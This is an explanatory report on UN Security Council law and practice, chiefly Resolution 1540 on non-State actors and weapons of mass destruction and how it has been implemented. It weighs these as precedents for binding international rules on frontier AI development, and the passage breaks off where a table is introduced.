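# Security Council Precedents for Binding Rules on Frontier AI: Resolution 1540 and the Ebola Response

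## What the Security Council can order, and how a resolution binds

The United Nations Security Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It can adopt decisions that every member state must carry out, including those not on the Council, while the General Assembly, where all member states sit, can for the most part only make recommendations. The Council has mostly used this power on particular wars and governments, but two of its resolutions reached further. In 2004, in Resolution 1540, it ordered all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private actors. In 2014, in Resolution 2177, it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace. Both are possible models for binding international rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a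 given time and the agents built on them. Whether either model would work depends first on what the Council may lawfully order and on how to tell an order from a recommendation.

### Votes and vetoes

The Council has fifteen members. Under Article 23 of the Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations, five of them are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

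Under Article 27(3), a decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution, although the phrase could be read to require all five permanent members to vote yes. The International Court of Justice (1971), the UN's principal court, rejected South Africa's argument that a resolution was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. It answered that Council members had long and consistently treated abstention as no bar, and that a permanent member wishing to stop a resolution has only to vote against it. That negative vote is the veto. By abstaining, a permanent member can let a text through without endorsing it. Procedural decisions, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda, need any nine votes and cannot be vetoed.

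A vote on Gaza in March 2024 illustrates both parts of the rule. Russia proposed an amendment to restore the word "permanent" to a demand for a ceasefire. Three members voted for it, the United States voted against and eleven abstained, so the amendment would have fallen short of nine votes even if the United States had supported it. The Council then adopted the unamended text as Resolution 2728 by fourteen votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The United Nations' *Security Council Demands Immediate Ceasefire in Gaza for Month of Ramadan* (2024) gives both tallies. If all five permanent members supported a resolution on AI, its sponsor would still need the votes of four of the ten elected members, plus one more for each permanent member that abstained instead.

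### What a binding decision does

In Article 25 of the Charter, members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". The International Court of Justice held that this covers states outside the Council and Council members that voted against the decision. Under Article 103, a member's Charter obligations prevail if they conflict with its obligations under any other international agreement. For example, if a trade agreement requires a state to let its firms sell computer chips to a partner country, and a Council decision forbids the sale, the state must follow the Council decision.

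These duties fall on states. The fullest survey of the subject, *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) by the independent research organisation Security Council Report, found that Council decisions bind member states and the UN itself, but that their effect on non-member states and regional organisations is uncertain. The Council sometimes addresses individuals and private groups directly, and the survey left open how far that practice would hold up. Most developers of frontier AI are companies, so the safest way for the Council to impose duties on them would be to order states to pass laws regulating them.

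Article 2(7) is an obstacle to that route because it bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, which would ordinarily include how a country regulates its own software industry. But the same paragraph exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which is one reason to expect anyone drafting binding rules on AI to use that chapter.

Under Article 39, which opens Chapter VII, the Council must first find that there is a threat to the peace, that the peace has already broken down or that a state has committed aggression. It can then recommend a response or order measures. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as trade embargoes and cutting communications, and Article 42 covers armed force. Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures in the meantime to keep a situation from getting worse.

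### Telling an order from an exhortation

A resolution has a preamble, which gives the background and reasons, followed by numbered operative paragraphs that each open with a verb. That verb is the best single clue to a paragraph's legal force. According to Security Council Report, a paragraph that begins with "decides" is binding, while one that begins with "urges" or "invites" only encourages action. It is unclear whether paragraphs that begin with "calls upon" or "endorses" are binding.

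Here is an invented pair:

- "Decides that all States shall license the training of frontier AI models."
- "Calls upon all States to license the training of frontier AI models."

A state that passed no licensing law would breach Article 25 under the first sentence, but would probably breach no obligation under the second. The Court's 1971 opinion makes the answer for the second sentence uncertain.

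That opinion concerned Namibia, which South Africa had governed under a League of Nations mandate. The General Assembly terminated the mandate, but South Africa stayed, and in Resolution 276 of 1970 the Council declared its presence illegal. An operative paragraph beginning "Calls upon all States" asked them to refrain from dealings with South Africa that were inconsistent with that finding. The International Court of Justice heard an argument that such language only exhorts, but it did not decide the point on the verb alone. It held that whether the Council has used its power to bind depends in each case on the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions invoked and any other circumstances that help to establish its legal consequences. An earlier resolution in the same series had recalled the members' obligations under Article 25. Taking the series together,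 the Court concluded that the paragraph was binding. It advised, by eleven votes to four, that member states had to recognise that South Africa's presence was illegal and avoid dealings that implied it was legal.

Under this test, a soft verb can create a duty, but the test is hard to apply with confidence. In Resolution 2728, for example, the Council "demanded" a ceasefire without invoking Chapter VII, and the American representative at once called the resolution "non-binding". The University of Liverpool's *Gaza war*, a legal commentary on the vote, applies the Namibia reasoning and concludes that the resolution is binding, because "demands" is mandatory language. Speeches in the Council support both readings. Sierra Leone's delegate said the parties were obliged to respect the demand, while Yemen's, speaking for the Arab Group, hoped the text would be a first step towards "a binding resolution".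 The Liverpool reading looks stronger on the wording alone. But no court is available to settle such disputes as they arise, and a government that prefers the weaker reading can usually find a respectable argument for it.

Besides resolutions, the Council issues presidential statements, in which the member holding its monthly presidency speaks for the Council as a whole. There is no vote, but all fifteen members must agree to the text, so even an elected member can block it. The Charter prescribes no form for binding decisions, but Security Council Report found that the Council makes them in resolutions, not in presidential statements or press statements. Under that practice, a presidential statement on AI could record a concern shared by the whole Council but would not oblige anyone to act on it.

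### A threat, a chapter and a duty

Determining that there is a threat to international peace, invoking Chapter VII and imposing a legally binding obligation are separate acts, though news reports often treat them as one. The Council has performed each without one or both of the others.

The Security Council can find a threat to peace without citing Chapter VII. It did so in Resolution 1376 in 2001, when it determined that the situation in the Democratic Republic of the Congo still threatened peace in the region, and again in the 2014 Ebola resolution.

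A resolution can invoke Chapter VII without imposing a duty, at least in a given paragraph. In Resolution 1782 of 2007, adopted under Chapter VII, the Council "urges" the parties in Côte d'Ivoire to cooperate more actively with its sanctions experts. A year earlier, in Resolution 1679, the Council invoked Chapter VII to make requests of the UN Secretary-General about a peacekeeping mission in Sudan, although such requests never need that authority. Security Council Report treats this as a way to put pressure on the Sudanese government, which was reluctant to admit the mission.

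Whether the Council can impose a duty without Chapter VII is more contested. In Resolution 1695 of 2006, the Council demanded that North Korea suspend its ballistic missile programme and "required" all states to stop missile technology from reaching the country. The text does not mention Chapter VII because China had reservations, but the British and Japanese representatives both described the resolution as binding. The Namibia opinion supports their view. The Court found the authority for the Namibia resolutions in the Council's general responsibility under Article 24. It reasoned that Article 25 would be superfluous if it applied only to enforcement measures, since Articles 48 and 49 already make those binding.

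France and the United Kingdom rejected this in the Council debates that followed the opinion. Both maintained that a decision binds member states only after the Council has made a finding under Article 39. Britain had argued nearly the reverse before the same Court in 1949, in a case against Albania, when it said it could not find "a shred of support" for confining Article 25 to Chapter VII. An advisory opinion does not bind states, so the disagreement has never been fully settled. Two of the five permanent members are on record supporting a narrow view, though neither has held to it consistently.

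Drafters who want to avoid later disputes over whether a resolution binds include an express finding of a threat, the phrase "acting under Chapter VII" and the verb "decides". The Chapter VII phrase first appeared in a resolution in 1968, in a compromise over sanctions on Southern Rhodesia. Before then, the Council used the same power but left the legal basis to inference. States have since come to fear the phrase as a step towards war, and sponsors usually reassure them by citing only Article 41, which excludes force. Russia and China were among the states that pressed for this limit in some of the resolutions on Iran and North Korea after 2006, and a sponsor of AI rules could offer it too. But each element that makes a text clearer also gives a reluctant government something to object to, and Security Council Report observes that agreement sometimes requires ambiguity.

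### How far Article 39 stretches

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. The leading judicial treatment of the term is a 1995 ruling by the Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Council had created by resolution in 1993. Duško Tadić, the first defendant to stand trial there, had argued that the Council had no power to set up a criminal court.

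The judges described a threat to the peace as "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression, and gave the Council very wide discretion in finding such a threat. But the Council was created by a treaty and is not above the law, so its findings must stay at least within the Purposes and Principles of the Charter. It is hard to say how much this excludes, because the judges did not elaborate. War had been under way in Yugoslavia long before the Council acted, and Tadić had dropped his objection to the threat finding. The passage on limits therefore did not decide the case, and it offers little guidance on a threat that involves no fighting.

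A finding about frontier AI would fall in that less certain area, though not obviously outside the Charter. Article 1 lists the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace" among the UN's purposes, so the Council need not wait for damage to occur. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes the Charter as technology-neutral, concerned with effects rather than the means that produce them, and the Council's findings as fundamentally political. Nobody has worked out which facts about an AI system would justify such a finding. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) lists this as one of five gaps in the Council's readiness.

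The Tadić ruling gives the Council wide discretion in choosing measures. Article 41 does not mention criminal courts, but the ICTY judges held that the article's list is only illustrative and that any measure qualifies if it does not involve armed force. By that reasoning, software licensing is not ruled out just because the list omits it. The judges also refused to assess a measure's legality by whether it had worked, so a duty could be lawful even if most states ignored it.

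There is also no regular way to challenge the Council in court. In the Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice disclaimed any power of judicial review over UN organs, though it still considered the objections to the resolutions before it. The ICTY judges likewise examined the Council's act only as far as necessary to confirm their own jurisdiction. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) concluded in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that, in practice, states must treat a resolution as valid unless the International Court takes up a case and rules otherwise. The Council's voting requirements constrain it more firmly than the courts do.

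### The duties proposed for frontier AI

A model at the frontier of AI one year may be ordinary the next, so many proposals set a legal threshold in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above the threshold, licensing rules would require developers to get a government's permission before training or releasing a model. Testing rules would require the developer or an outside body to check the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Security rules would protect the model's weights, its trained parameters, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Such rules are hard to reconcile with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Developers would also have to report serious incidents to an authority within a set time. Some proposals would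 ban certain uses outright, whoever built the model. To put any of these rules into a resolution, the Council would have to tell governments what their own law must contain, and most of those governments have no frontier developer on their territory. Could the Council impose such duties, and would states carry them out?

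## Resolution 1540: how the Council made law for every state in 2004

Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, is the closest the Council has come to imposing duties of that kind. It bound every government, although most had no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and no industry able to build them.

The Council had done something similar only once before. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373, which treated international terrorism in general as a threat to peace. The resolution required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge, and it set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee to receive their reports. Until then, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst observed, the Council had used Chapter VII only for particular situations or conduct. Lawyers call resolutions like 1373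 Council legislation because they impose general duties on all states, with no time limit and no link to one conflict or country.

Resolution 1373 drew on a treaty against terrorist financing that states had recently negotiated. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, argued that the treaty gave Resolution 1373 political legitimacy, whereas the later Resolution 1540 demanded more of states and had no similar source of legitimacy.

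### From a speech to a draft

On 23 September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Council to adopt a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He wanted all UN members to criminalise proliferation, enact strict export controls and secure sensitive materials inside their borders. Britain had also been considering new measures. Early that year, it had circulated a paper within the European Union suggesting a Counter-Proliferation Committee, drawing on the experience of the Counter-Terrorism Committee.

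Both governments saw a gap in the existing treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 were meant mainly to stop weapons spreading from one state to another. But Ahlström pointed out in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* that the chemical treaty already obliges its parties to pass criminal laws binding individuals, and that the biological treaty has a less detailed clause to the same effect. The nuclear treaty has no equivalent, and amending it would have meant years of difficult negotiation.

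Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist known as the father of Pakistan's nuclear bomb, had been running a smuggling network that sold nuclear technology abroad. In February 2004, while the resolution was being drafted, Bush described how investigators had traced centrifuge parts found on a ship bound for Libya to a factory in Malaysia that worked for the network. The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* cites these revelations and the attacks of 2001 as the Council's motive for acting. But Bush had proposed the resolution five months earlier, which suggests that the revelations played a smaller role. The Khan affair probably explains the urgency of the last few months better than it explains the idea for the resolution. It also widened the concern somewhat, because private individuals now appeared as sellers of weapons technology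 as well as buyers.

The United States and Britain worked on the text first and then brought in France, Russia and China. Datan reports that the five had a first draft in October 2003, but Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN* (2004) dates the start of their talks to December. Russia had its own informal draft, new versions sometimes appeared every three or four days, and China was the last of the five to agree. The talks were closed, but other governments and campaign groups were reading leaked early drafts well before the United States formally presented one to the full Council on 24 March 2004.

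The ten elected members then had five weeks to consider the draft. Six states (Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland) asked for an open debate, which is unusual for a draft resolution, and on 22 April about fifty governments spoke for up to four minutes each. According to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, American officials wanted a vote in April, while Germany held the Council's presidency, because Pakistan, the member with the most objections, would take over in May. The sponsors revised the draft three times, and all fifteen members voted for it on 28 April.

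### What the bargaining changed

China objected to the word "interdict" in a draft of December 2003, which called on states "to cooperate to prevent, and if necessary interdict, shipments" that would contribute to proliferation. Earlier that year the United States had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of states willing to stop and search suspect cargoes, and China doubted that intercepting ships was legal. The draft of 24 March 2004 no longer contained the word. In the open debate at the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), China's ambassador said the sponsors had deleted the reference at his delegation's request. In *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council*, the American ambassador, Negroponte (2004), did not answer when reporters asked whether this had been done in exchange for China's support.

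The concession was small, because the paragraph on interdiction began with "calls upon" and so would probably not have bound anyone. In its replacement, the Council still asks states to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". Explaining his reading of that phrase after the vote, the American representative, James Cunningham, urged all countries to "stop, impede, intercept and otherwise prevent" the traffic (UN Security Council, *4956th meeting*, 2004). China had removed the Council's endorsement of interdiction, but the United States gave up nothing that it was already doing at sea.

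Other changes came after 24 March, when the remaining members joined in. The main ones are these:

| Subject | Draft of 24 March 2004 | Text adopted on 28 April 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| State support for non-State actors | The Council "calls upon" states to refrain | The Council "decides" that states shall refrain |
| Laws against non-State actors | States shall adopt them | States shall adopt them "in accordance with their national procedures" |
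| Existing weapons treaties | All states should adopt and implement them | States that are parties should implement them |
| Past conduct | No wording | "Henceforth" added to the preamble |
| Disarmament | No mention | Two mentions, both in the preamble |
| Life of the Committee | Six months at most | Two years at most |
| First national report | Within 90 days | Within six months, covering steps taken or intended |

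Pakistan announced the most gains. It has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, so it opposed language urging all states to adopt that treaty, and it got the narrower wording. It also obtained the word "henceforth", which its ambassador, Munir Akram, read as a guarantee that the resolution would not apply to events before its adoption. Arms Control Today linked this to the Khan affair, for which Pakistan did not want to answer to other governments. At Pakistan's request, the sponsors also put the paragraphs beginning with "decides" first, so that nobody could mistake the later ones for orders. Akram still told the UN Security Council that his country would accept no inspection of its nuclear facilities.

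The first row of the table shows a change in the opposite direction. In March the text only urged states not to help non-State actors, but by the time of the vote this was a binding ban, so wider consultation did not simply dilute the text.

The sponsors set a two-year limit on the Committee as a compromise between states that wanted it to last longer than first proposed and states that wanted an end date. Datan reports that the United States at first resisted having any follow-up body, and the March draft gave the Committee only six months. Britain, Germany, Chile and the European Union all argued in the open debate for a two-year term, Canada warned that six months would be a handicap, and Russia wanted at least one year. Algeria asked for an expiry date, and Pakistan welcomed the one in the final resolution.

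Sanctions are harder to trace because the March draft had no sanctions clause to remove. Other states were alarmed that the draft combined Chapter VII with a paragraph, still in the final text, saying the Council intended to take "further decisions" if required. The United States and Britain had invaded Iraq a year earlier, citing older resolutions as their authority. In March, a spokesman at the US mission added to the alarm by confirming to Arms Control Today that a government in breach might face the threat of sanctions or military force.

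The sponsors responded with assurances in the open debate. Britain's representative said that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision, and Cunningham said that the draft was "not about enforcement". Pakistan complained the same day that the sponsors were reluctant to write most of their promises into the text, and they never added the assurance about enforcement. It still has some legal weight, because the International Court's Namibia test includes the discussions leading to a resolution, but a government relying on it has to cite speeches. The day after the vote, an American official described the resolution to Arms Control Today as the toughest mandate the UN can give.

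The records show no comparable concession to Russia, which co-sponsored the text. Russia's representative stressed that the resolution would not affect existing treaties or peaceful technical cooperation, but the March draft already addressed both.

Brazil, Algeria and Benin wanted Chapter VII to apply only to the first three paragraphs. Brazil and Algeria also doubted that the Council needed to invoke it at all, since Article 25 already makes the Council's decisions binding. The sponsors kept the whole text under Chapter VII, and Brazil said after voting in favour that it still saw no need for this. Germany regretted that it had not secured language on verification or a mention of disarmament in the operative paragraphs.

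### The five paragraphs that begin with "decides"

The preamble of *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) opens by determining that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery threatens international peace and security. Ahlström noted that this wording covers all proliferation, including by states, and does not refer to any particular crisis. The preamble ends with the words "Acting under Chapter VII", and the Council's decisions follow.

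Paragraph 1 forbids states to give any form of support to non-State actors who are trying to obtain, move or use the weapons.

Paragraph 2 orders states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-State actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery. The prohibition must also cover attempts, accomplices and those who provide help or money. It applies "in particular" to terrorist purposes but is not limited to them, so it also covers a smuggler motivated only by profit. The British and American ambassadors both described this as a duty to criminalise, though the paragraph does not contain the word "criminal".

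Paragraph 3 is the most demanding, because it requires a working administration as well as a statute. States must set up domestic controls over the weapons, their means of delivery and related materials, under four headings:

- accounting for such items and securing them in production, use, storage and transport;
- physical protection;
- border controls and policing to detect and stop illicit trafficking and brokering;
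- export controls, which must also deal with transit, trans-shipment, re-export, financing and the identity of the end user, and which must carry criminal or civil penalties.

Paragraph 3, unlike the first two, is not limited to non-State actors. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read it as applying to everyone who handles the items it covers, including states and industry. A government that runs its own uranium plant must therefore guard and account for the material inside, and one with a busy port must control what passes through it, even if the country has no nuclear industry.

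In paragraph 4 the Council created the 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, to report on how states carry out the resolution. Although the paragraph begins with "decides", it only "calls upon" states to submit a first report. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes all member states as obliged to report, but "calls upon" supports a weaker reading, and Cunningham himself said that the resolution "asked" for reports.

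Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution may conflict with or alter the rights and duties of parties to the three weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the two agencies that verify compliance with the nuclear and chemical treaties. Without this clause, Article 103 of the Charter might have let the resolution override treaty rights, such as the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

The remaining paragraphs are exhortations, in which the Council calls on states to draw up control lists where necessary, invites those with the means to help those without, and encourages dialogue.

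### Whom and what the duties cover

Council resolutions rarely define their terms, but Resolution 1540 does so in a footnote, "for the purpose of this resolution only". It defines a non-State actor as any person or organisation acting without lawful authority from any state in the activity concerned. This covers a company that ships chemical weapons without a licence as well as a terrorist cell, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst concluded that the definition includes ordinary businesses. It excludes a private contractor that builds warheads for its own government with that government's lawful approval.

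It is less clear how the definition applies to Khan, whose activities had made the subject so urgent. Ahlström treated the Khan network as a clear example of a non-State actor working for money. Datan doubted this, because the network was closely tied to the Pakistani state and officials had blurred the lines of authority. The answer depends largely on the footnote's phrase "lawful authority". If officials knowingly allowed the sales without legal power to approve them, the network would still fall within the definition, but an outsider would find that very hard to prove.

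The resolution defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery, provided that a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement covers them or a national control list includes them. This covers many dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. South Africa warned that the controls might affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics, and it asked for a clear list of items. The resolution contains no such list, and it does not specify which treaties and arrangements are relevant or, as Ahlström pointed out, whose national list counts. Pakistan denied that lists drawn up by closed groups of exporting countries could bind states outside those groups. Israel suggested adding "services" to the definition, but the Council did not do so.

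The phrase "appropriate effective" leaves even more to interpretation. It qualifies the laws in paragraph 2 and nearly every measure in paragraph 3, but the resolution never explains it. Switzerland complained before the vote that it was too imprecise. In March the US mission had admitted that nobody had yet developed standards for judging governments' compliance. France's ambassador presented the vagueness as deliberate, saying the Council would set the goals and each state would define its own penalties, regulations and practical measures.

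Suppose two countries each catch a firm exporting centrifuge parts without a licence. One sends the directors to prison and the other imposes a fine. Both can claim to comply, since paragraph 3 allows criminal or civil penalties. A third country has a strict statute but no customs officers trained to recognise the parts. It is probably in breach, because the paragraph requires it to enforce controls as well as establish them. But the resolution doesn't assign anyone to decide whether a state is in breach. The Committee reports to the Council, which would have to take a further decision that any permanent member could veto.

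### May fifteen states legislate for all?

Spain, a sponsor, said that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community". Other sponsors avoided the word "legislating". Pakistan justified its vote by saying that the resolution left specific legislation to each state. This is true of penalties and procedures, but less convincing for the core of paragraph 2, which lists the acts that every country's law must forbid.

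India, which was not on the Council and had no vote, objected that the UN Security Council was trying both to define the rules on proliferation and to monitor compliance with them. "But who will monitor the monitors?" its ambassador asked. He was concerned about the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, and said that India would not accept norms prescribed from outside on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction. Indonesia argued that states can take on legal obligations only voluntarily. Egypt's representative told the afternoon session, the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), that the Charter gives the Council authority to safeguard the Charter but not to legislate. Mexico worried about the precedent for "other new issues on the world agenda". The American legal scholar Daniel Joyner has argued that the Council exceeded its Charter powers by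 making general non-proliferation law.

Every UN member agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions when it ratified the Charter. That includes India, which had stayed out of the NPT for decades and so was not bound by it. Critics who object that the Council imposed Resolution 1540 without states' consent therefore need to show that this advance consent does not extend to general rules.

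Some lawyers maintain that the Council may use Chapter VII only in a specific situation. Article 39 gives them little support, because it refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to come from a particular place. Ahlström replied that the restriction comes from the Council's past habits, not from the wording. He also relied on the Tadić ruling that Article 41 does not give a closed list of measures, and concluded that nothing in the Charter puts Resolution 1540 manifestly beyond the Council's powers. He did record a more pointed objection. The Charter lets the Council and the Assembly only make recommendations on the general regulation of armaments, and in 1986 the International Court held that states are bound only by the arms limits they have accepted. This objection has some force against general rules on a state's own weapons, but much less against rules on private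 citizens.

Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer writing after Resolution 1373, also welcomed the Council's new practice of imposing general duties on states. He thought ordinary lawmaking was too slow and that the practice would be a useful tool if the Council handled it prudently. In 2005, Stefan Talmon accepted such duties as long as they were necessary for keeping the peace and proportionate to the threat.

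Speed was also the sponsors' main argument in 2004. Britain said that nobody could know how long a treaty would take or whether states would agree on one, and Singapore said that time was not on their side. A UN convention on nuclear terrorism had already been under negotiation for about six years, which supported their view. But agreement on a treaty was still possible. The General Assembly adopted the convention in April 2005, less than a year after Resolution 1540, although it still needed signatures and ratifications.

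Urgency is a better argument for a temporary rule than for a permanent one. Switzerland wanted states to treat the measures as provisional, New Zealand called them a stopgap, and Algeria and Pakistan hoped that a treaty would follow soon. But the resolution set an expiry date only for the Committee, and the duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 remain in force more than twenty years later.

### The argument from acceptance

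Ahlström mentions a further defence, which does not depend on any interpretation of the Charter. Even if the Council overstepped its powers, member states might cure the defect by later treating the resolution as valid. On this view, the best evidence that they have done so is how far they carry it out.

States gave many early signs of accepting Resolution 1540. Over a hundred governments submitted reports within about a year. In the autumn of 2004, India co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists that referred to Resolution 1540, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. But in a Council debate in February 2007, Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role, and Cuba about the ambiguities in Resolution 1540. Acceptance is also hard to infer from what states do, because a government that tightens its export laws may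 be obeying the Council or may simply want tighter laws.

A better test came when the Council legislated again. On 24 September 2014, alarmed by the thousands of people travelling to fight for Islamic State in Syria and Iraq, it adopted Resolution 2178 under Chapter VII. The resolution ordered all states to make it a serious criminal offence to travel abroad, or try to, in order to commit terrorist acts or train for them, and to finance or organise such journeys. As in 2004, the Council left much to national law, including the definition of terrorism. The vote was again unanimous. More than a hundred states, a majority of the UN's members, co-sponsored the text, which suggests that most governments had not merely put up with Resolutions 1373 and 1540 as one-off emergency measures.

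That strongly supports the defenders, but only on a narrow range of subjects. All three resolutions require states to act against private persons and grew out of fear of terrorism, so a government that supported one of them conceded little about other subjects. Between the second and third, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1887 (2009), which reaffirmed Resolution 1540 and then turned to matters closer to states' own interests, including nuclear testing, disarmament and the export of nuclear fuel technology. The Council called upon, urged and encouraged states to act on these matters, but imposed no new duties. Mexico's worry about other new issues on the agenda has therefore never really been tested. A resolution licensing AI developers would test it, because most of them have nothing to do with terrorism.

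### Why nobody voted no

The Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* (2024) attributes the resolution's adoption to international unity after the shock of the 2001 attacks and the exposure of Khan, and says such unity is hard to imagine today. No government wanted to appear to defend terrorists' access to nerve gas, and even the sharpest critics in the open debate began by endorsing the resolution's aim.

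The permanent members were probably comfortable with the details because the resolution required little change to their laws, not because of shock. All five already belonged to the three weapons treaties and had export controls of some kind. Britain's representative said in the open debate that states with strong laws might need to do nothing more, and his government later circulated a draft of its national report as a model for others.

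The resolution also left the permanent members' own arsenals safe. Its prohibitions concerned non-State actors, which by definition exclude a state's weapons programme. Paragraph 5 left the NPT as it was, and the text mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Paragraph 3 does require nuclear powers to guard their stockpiles, but they have every reason to do that anyway. Spain's ambassador acknowledged that the resolution would not make states with such weapons disarm any faster. South Africa, Iran, Cuba and many others objected to exactly this, though it is hard to see how a text that met their objection could have escaped a veto. Pakistan, whose arsenal was outside the NPT, needed and received the same protection in writing.

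Most of the new work therefore fell to governments with little to control. The Philippines, which co-sponsored the final text, had raised this when it opened the debate on 22 April. Its ambassador said his country produced no weapons of mass destruction and so had "nothing to proliferate", yet would have the same obligations as countries that produced them.

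## Resolution 1540 in practice: reports, gaps and disputes over monitoring

By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the 1540 Committee at least a first report on their laws, as requested. They included many that, like the Philippines, had little to control. States have been slower to carry out the resolution's duties. In 2016, the Committee found that the average state had fewer than half of the laws and controls on its checklist, and its members have argued ever since about how far its experts may go in following up on the missing measures.

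### From national report to comprehensive review

Each government first submits a national report describing what it has done about each duty. By March 2022, when the chair of the 1540 Committee told the Council that Mozambique had sent its first report, 185 states had reported. That number has not changed since. The Committee wrote to the eight remaining states in June 2024 and again in September 2025, but none had reported by March 2026.

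Many of the reports are old. The *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016), which set out that year's review findings, counted 430 first and additional reports, 77 per cent of them from 2004 to 2008. Sixty-three states had reported only once. The total had risen to 539 by August 2025, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025), but only two states had sent additional information since the previous briefing in March 2024.

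The Group of Experts, which assists the Committee, enters what it learns in a matrix, a table with the same rows for every country. One row, for example, concerns a ban on non-State actors possessing biological weapons, with space for the law and the penalties for breaking it. Because so many reports are out of date, the experts increasingly rely on other official government information. They send each draft matrix to the government concerned, and the Committee approves and publishes the final version. The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* describes the tables, which contain no overall grade, as a reference tool for technical assistance and for dialogue with states.

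A government that cannot meet a duty alone can ask for help with legal drafting, training or equipment, and the Committee passes the request to possible donors. This matching has worked poorly. Between 2011 and 2016 the Committee received 14 requests and 45 offers, but Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) found very few cases in which an offer addressed the request and led to assistance. The record probably understates the help that states received. In a background paper for the review, the 1540 Committee (2016) noted that its experts knew of several aid programmes in the countries concerned, most of which had not been officially reported to it. Many donors are at least nominally willing to help. In November 2025, the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) listed 46 states and 20 international and regional organisations that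 had offered assistance. A few months earlier, the Committee had 33 requests on record from 24 states.

The Committee also encourages each government to name a point of contact, an official who deals with the Committee and coordinates the ministries at home. By March 2026, 157 states had done so, though a named official is not necessarily an active one. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* cites a survey that reached the contacts of 105 of the 123 states that had one in 2020. Only 34 replied. Many of them had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their own role, and the officials who did not reply are unlikely to have been better informed.

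Some governments go further and write a voluntary action plan, which sets out the laws and controls they still intend to adopt. Thirty-nine states have submitted 48 of these plans since 2007, and Costa Rica is now preparing one. The *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, reports that more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions met to work on the plan at a German-funded workshop in San José in April 2026.

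Every few years the Committee combines the results of the matrices in a comprehensive review. These reviews have become tied to decisions about extending the Committee's mandate, which the Council limited to two years in 2004. After two short renewals, the Council extended the mandate for ten years in Resolution 1977 of 2011 and gave the Group of Experts formal status. In Resolution 2325 of 2016 it endorsed that year's review. The pandemic delayed the next review, so the Council extended the mandate for short periods, the last time in Resolution 2622 of February 2022. In November 2022, it extended the mandate to the end of November 2032 in Resolution 2663.

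### Visits by invitation

The Council has never given the Committee power to inspect a laboratory or fine a government. If a state ignores its duties, many entries in its matrix stay blank, and the Committee may write to it. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a state solely for failing to pass the laws that Resolution 1540 requires.

The Committee visits a state only when invited. It made its first visit in 2011 and had made 21 by the spring of 2016. In the year to November 2025 it visited four states to help them with their action plans. During visits, Committee members and experts meet officials from the relevant ministries, go through the gaps and sometimes help draft a report, but they don't search anything.

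According to the Stimson Center, the experts, unlike those of other Council committees, have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted. They are also not allowed to tell a government which gap to close first, because all parts of the resolution formally carry equal weight. A small country with a busy port and few government lawyers, for example, would get no official advice on whether to start with cargo controls or a ban on private possession of nuclear missiles. The choice tends to depend on the government's existing priorities and what donors are willing to fund.

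### What the 2016 count measured

The 2016 review checked 193 states against a list of 332 possible measures each, or 64,076 in all. The experts found 30,632 of them, or 48 per cent. States had 66 per cent of the possible measures for the prohibitions in paragraph 2. Subtracting those from the totals gives about 42 per cent for the controls in paragraph 3. Controls cost more because states must keep paying customs officers to enforce them, whereas a ban on private nuclear weapons mainly requires passing a law.

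The table combines figures from the review with others from the background paper.

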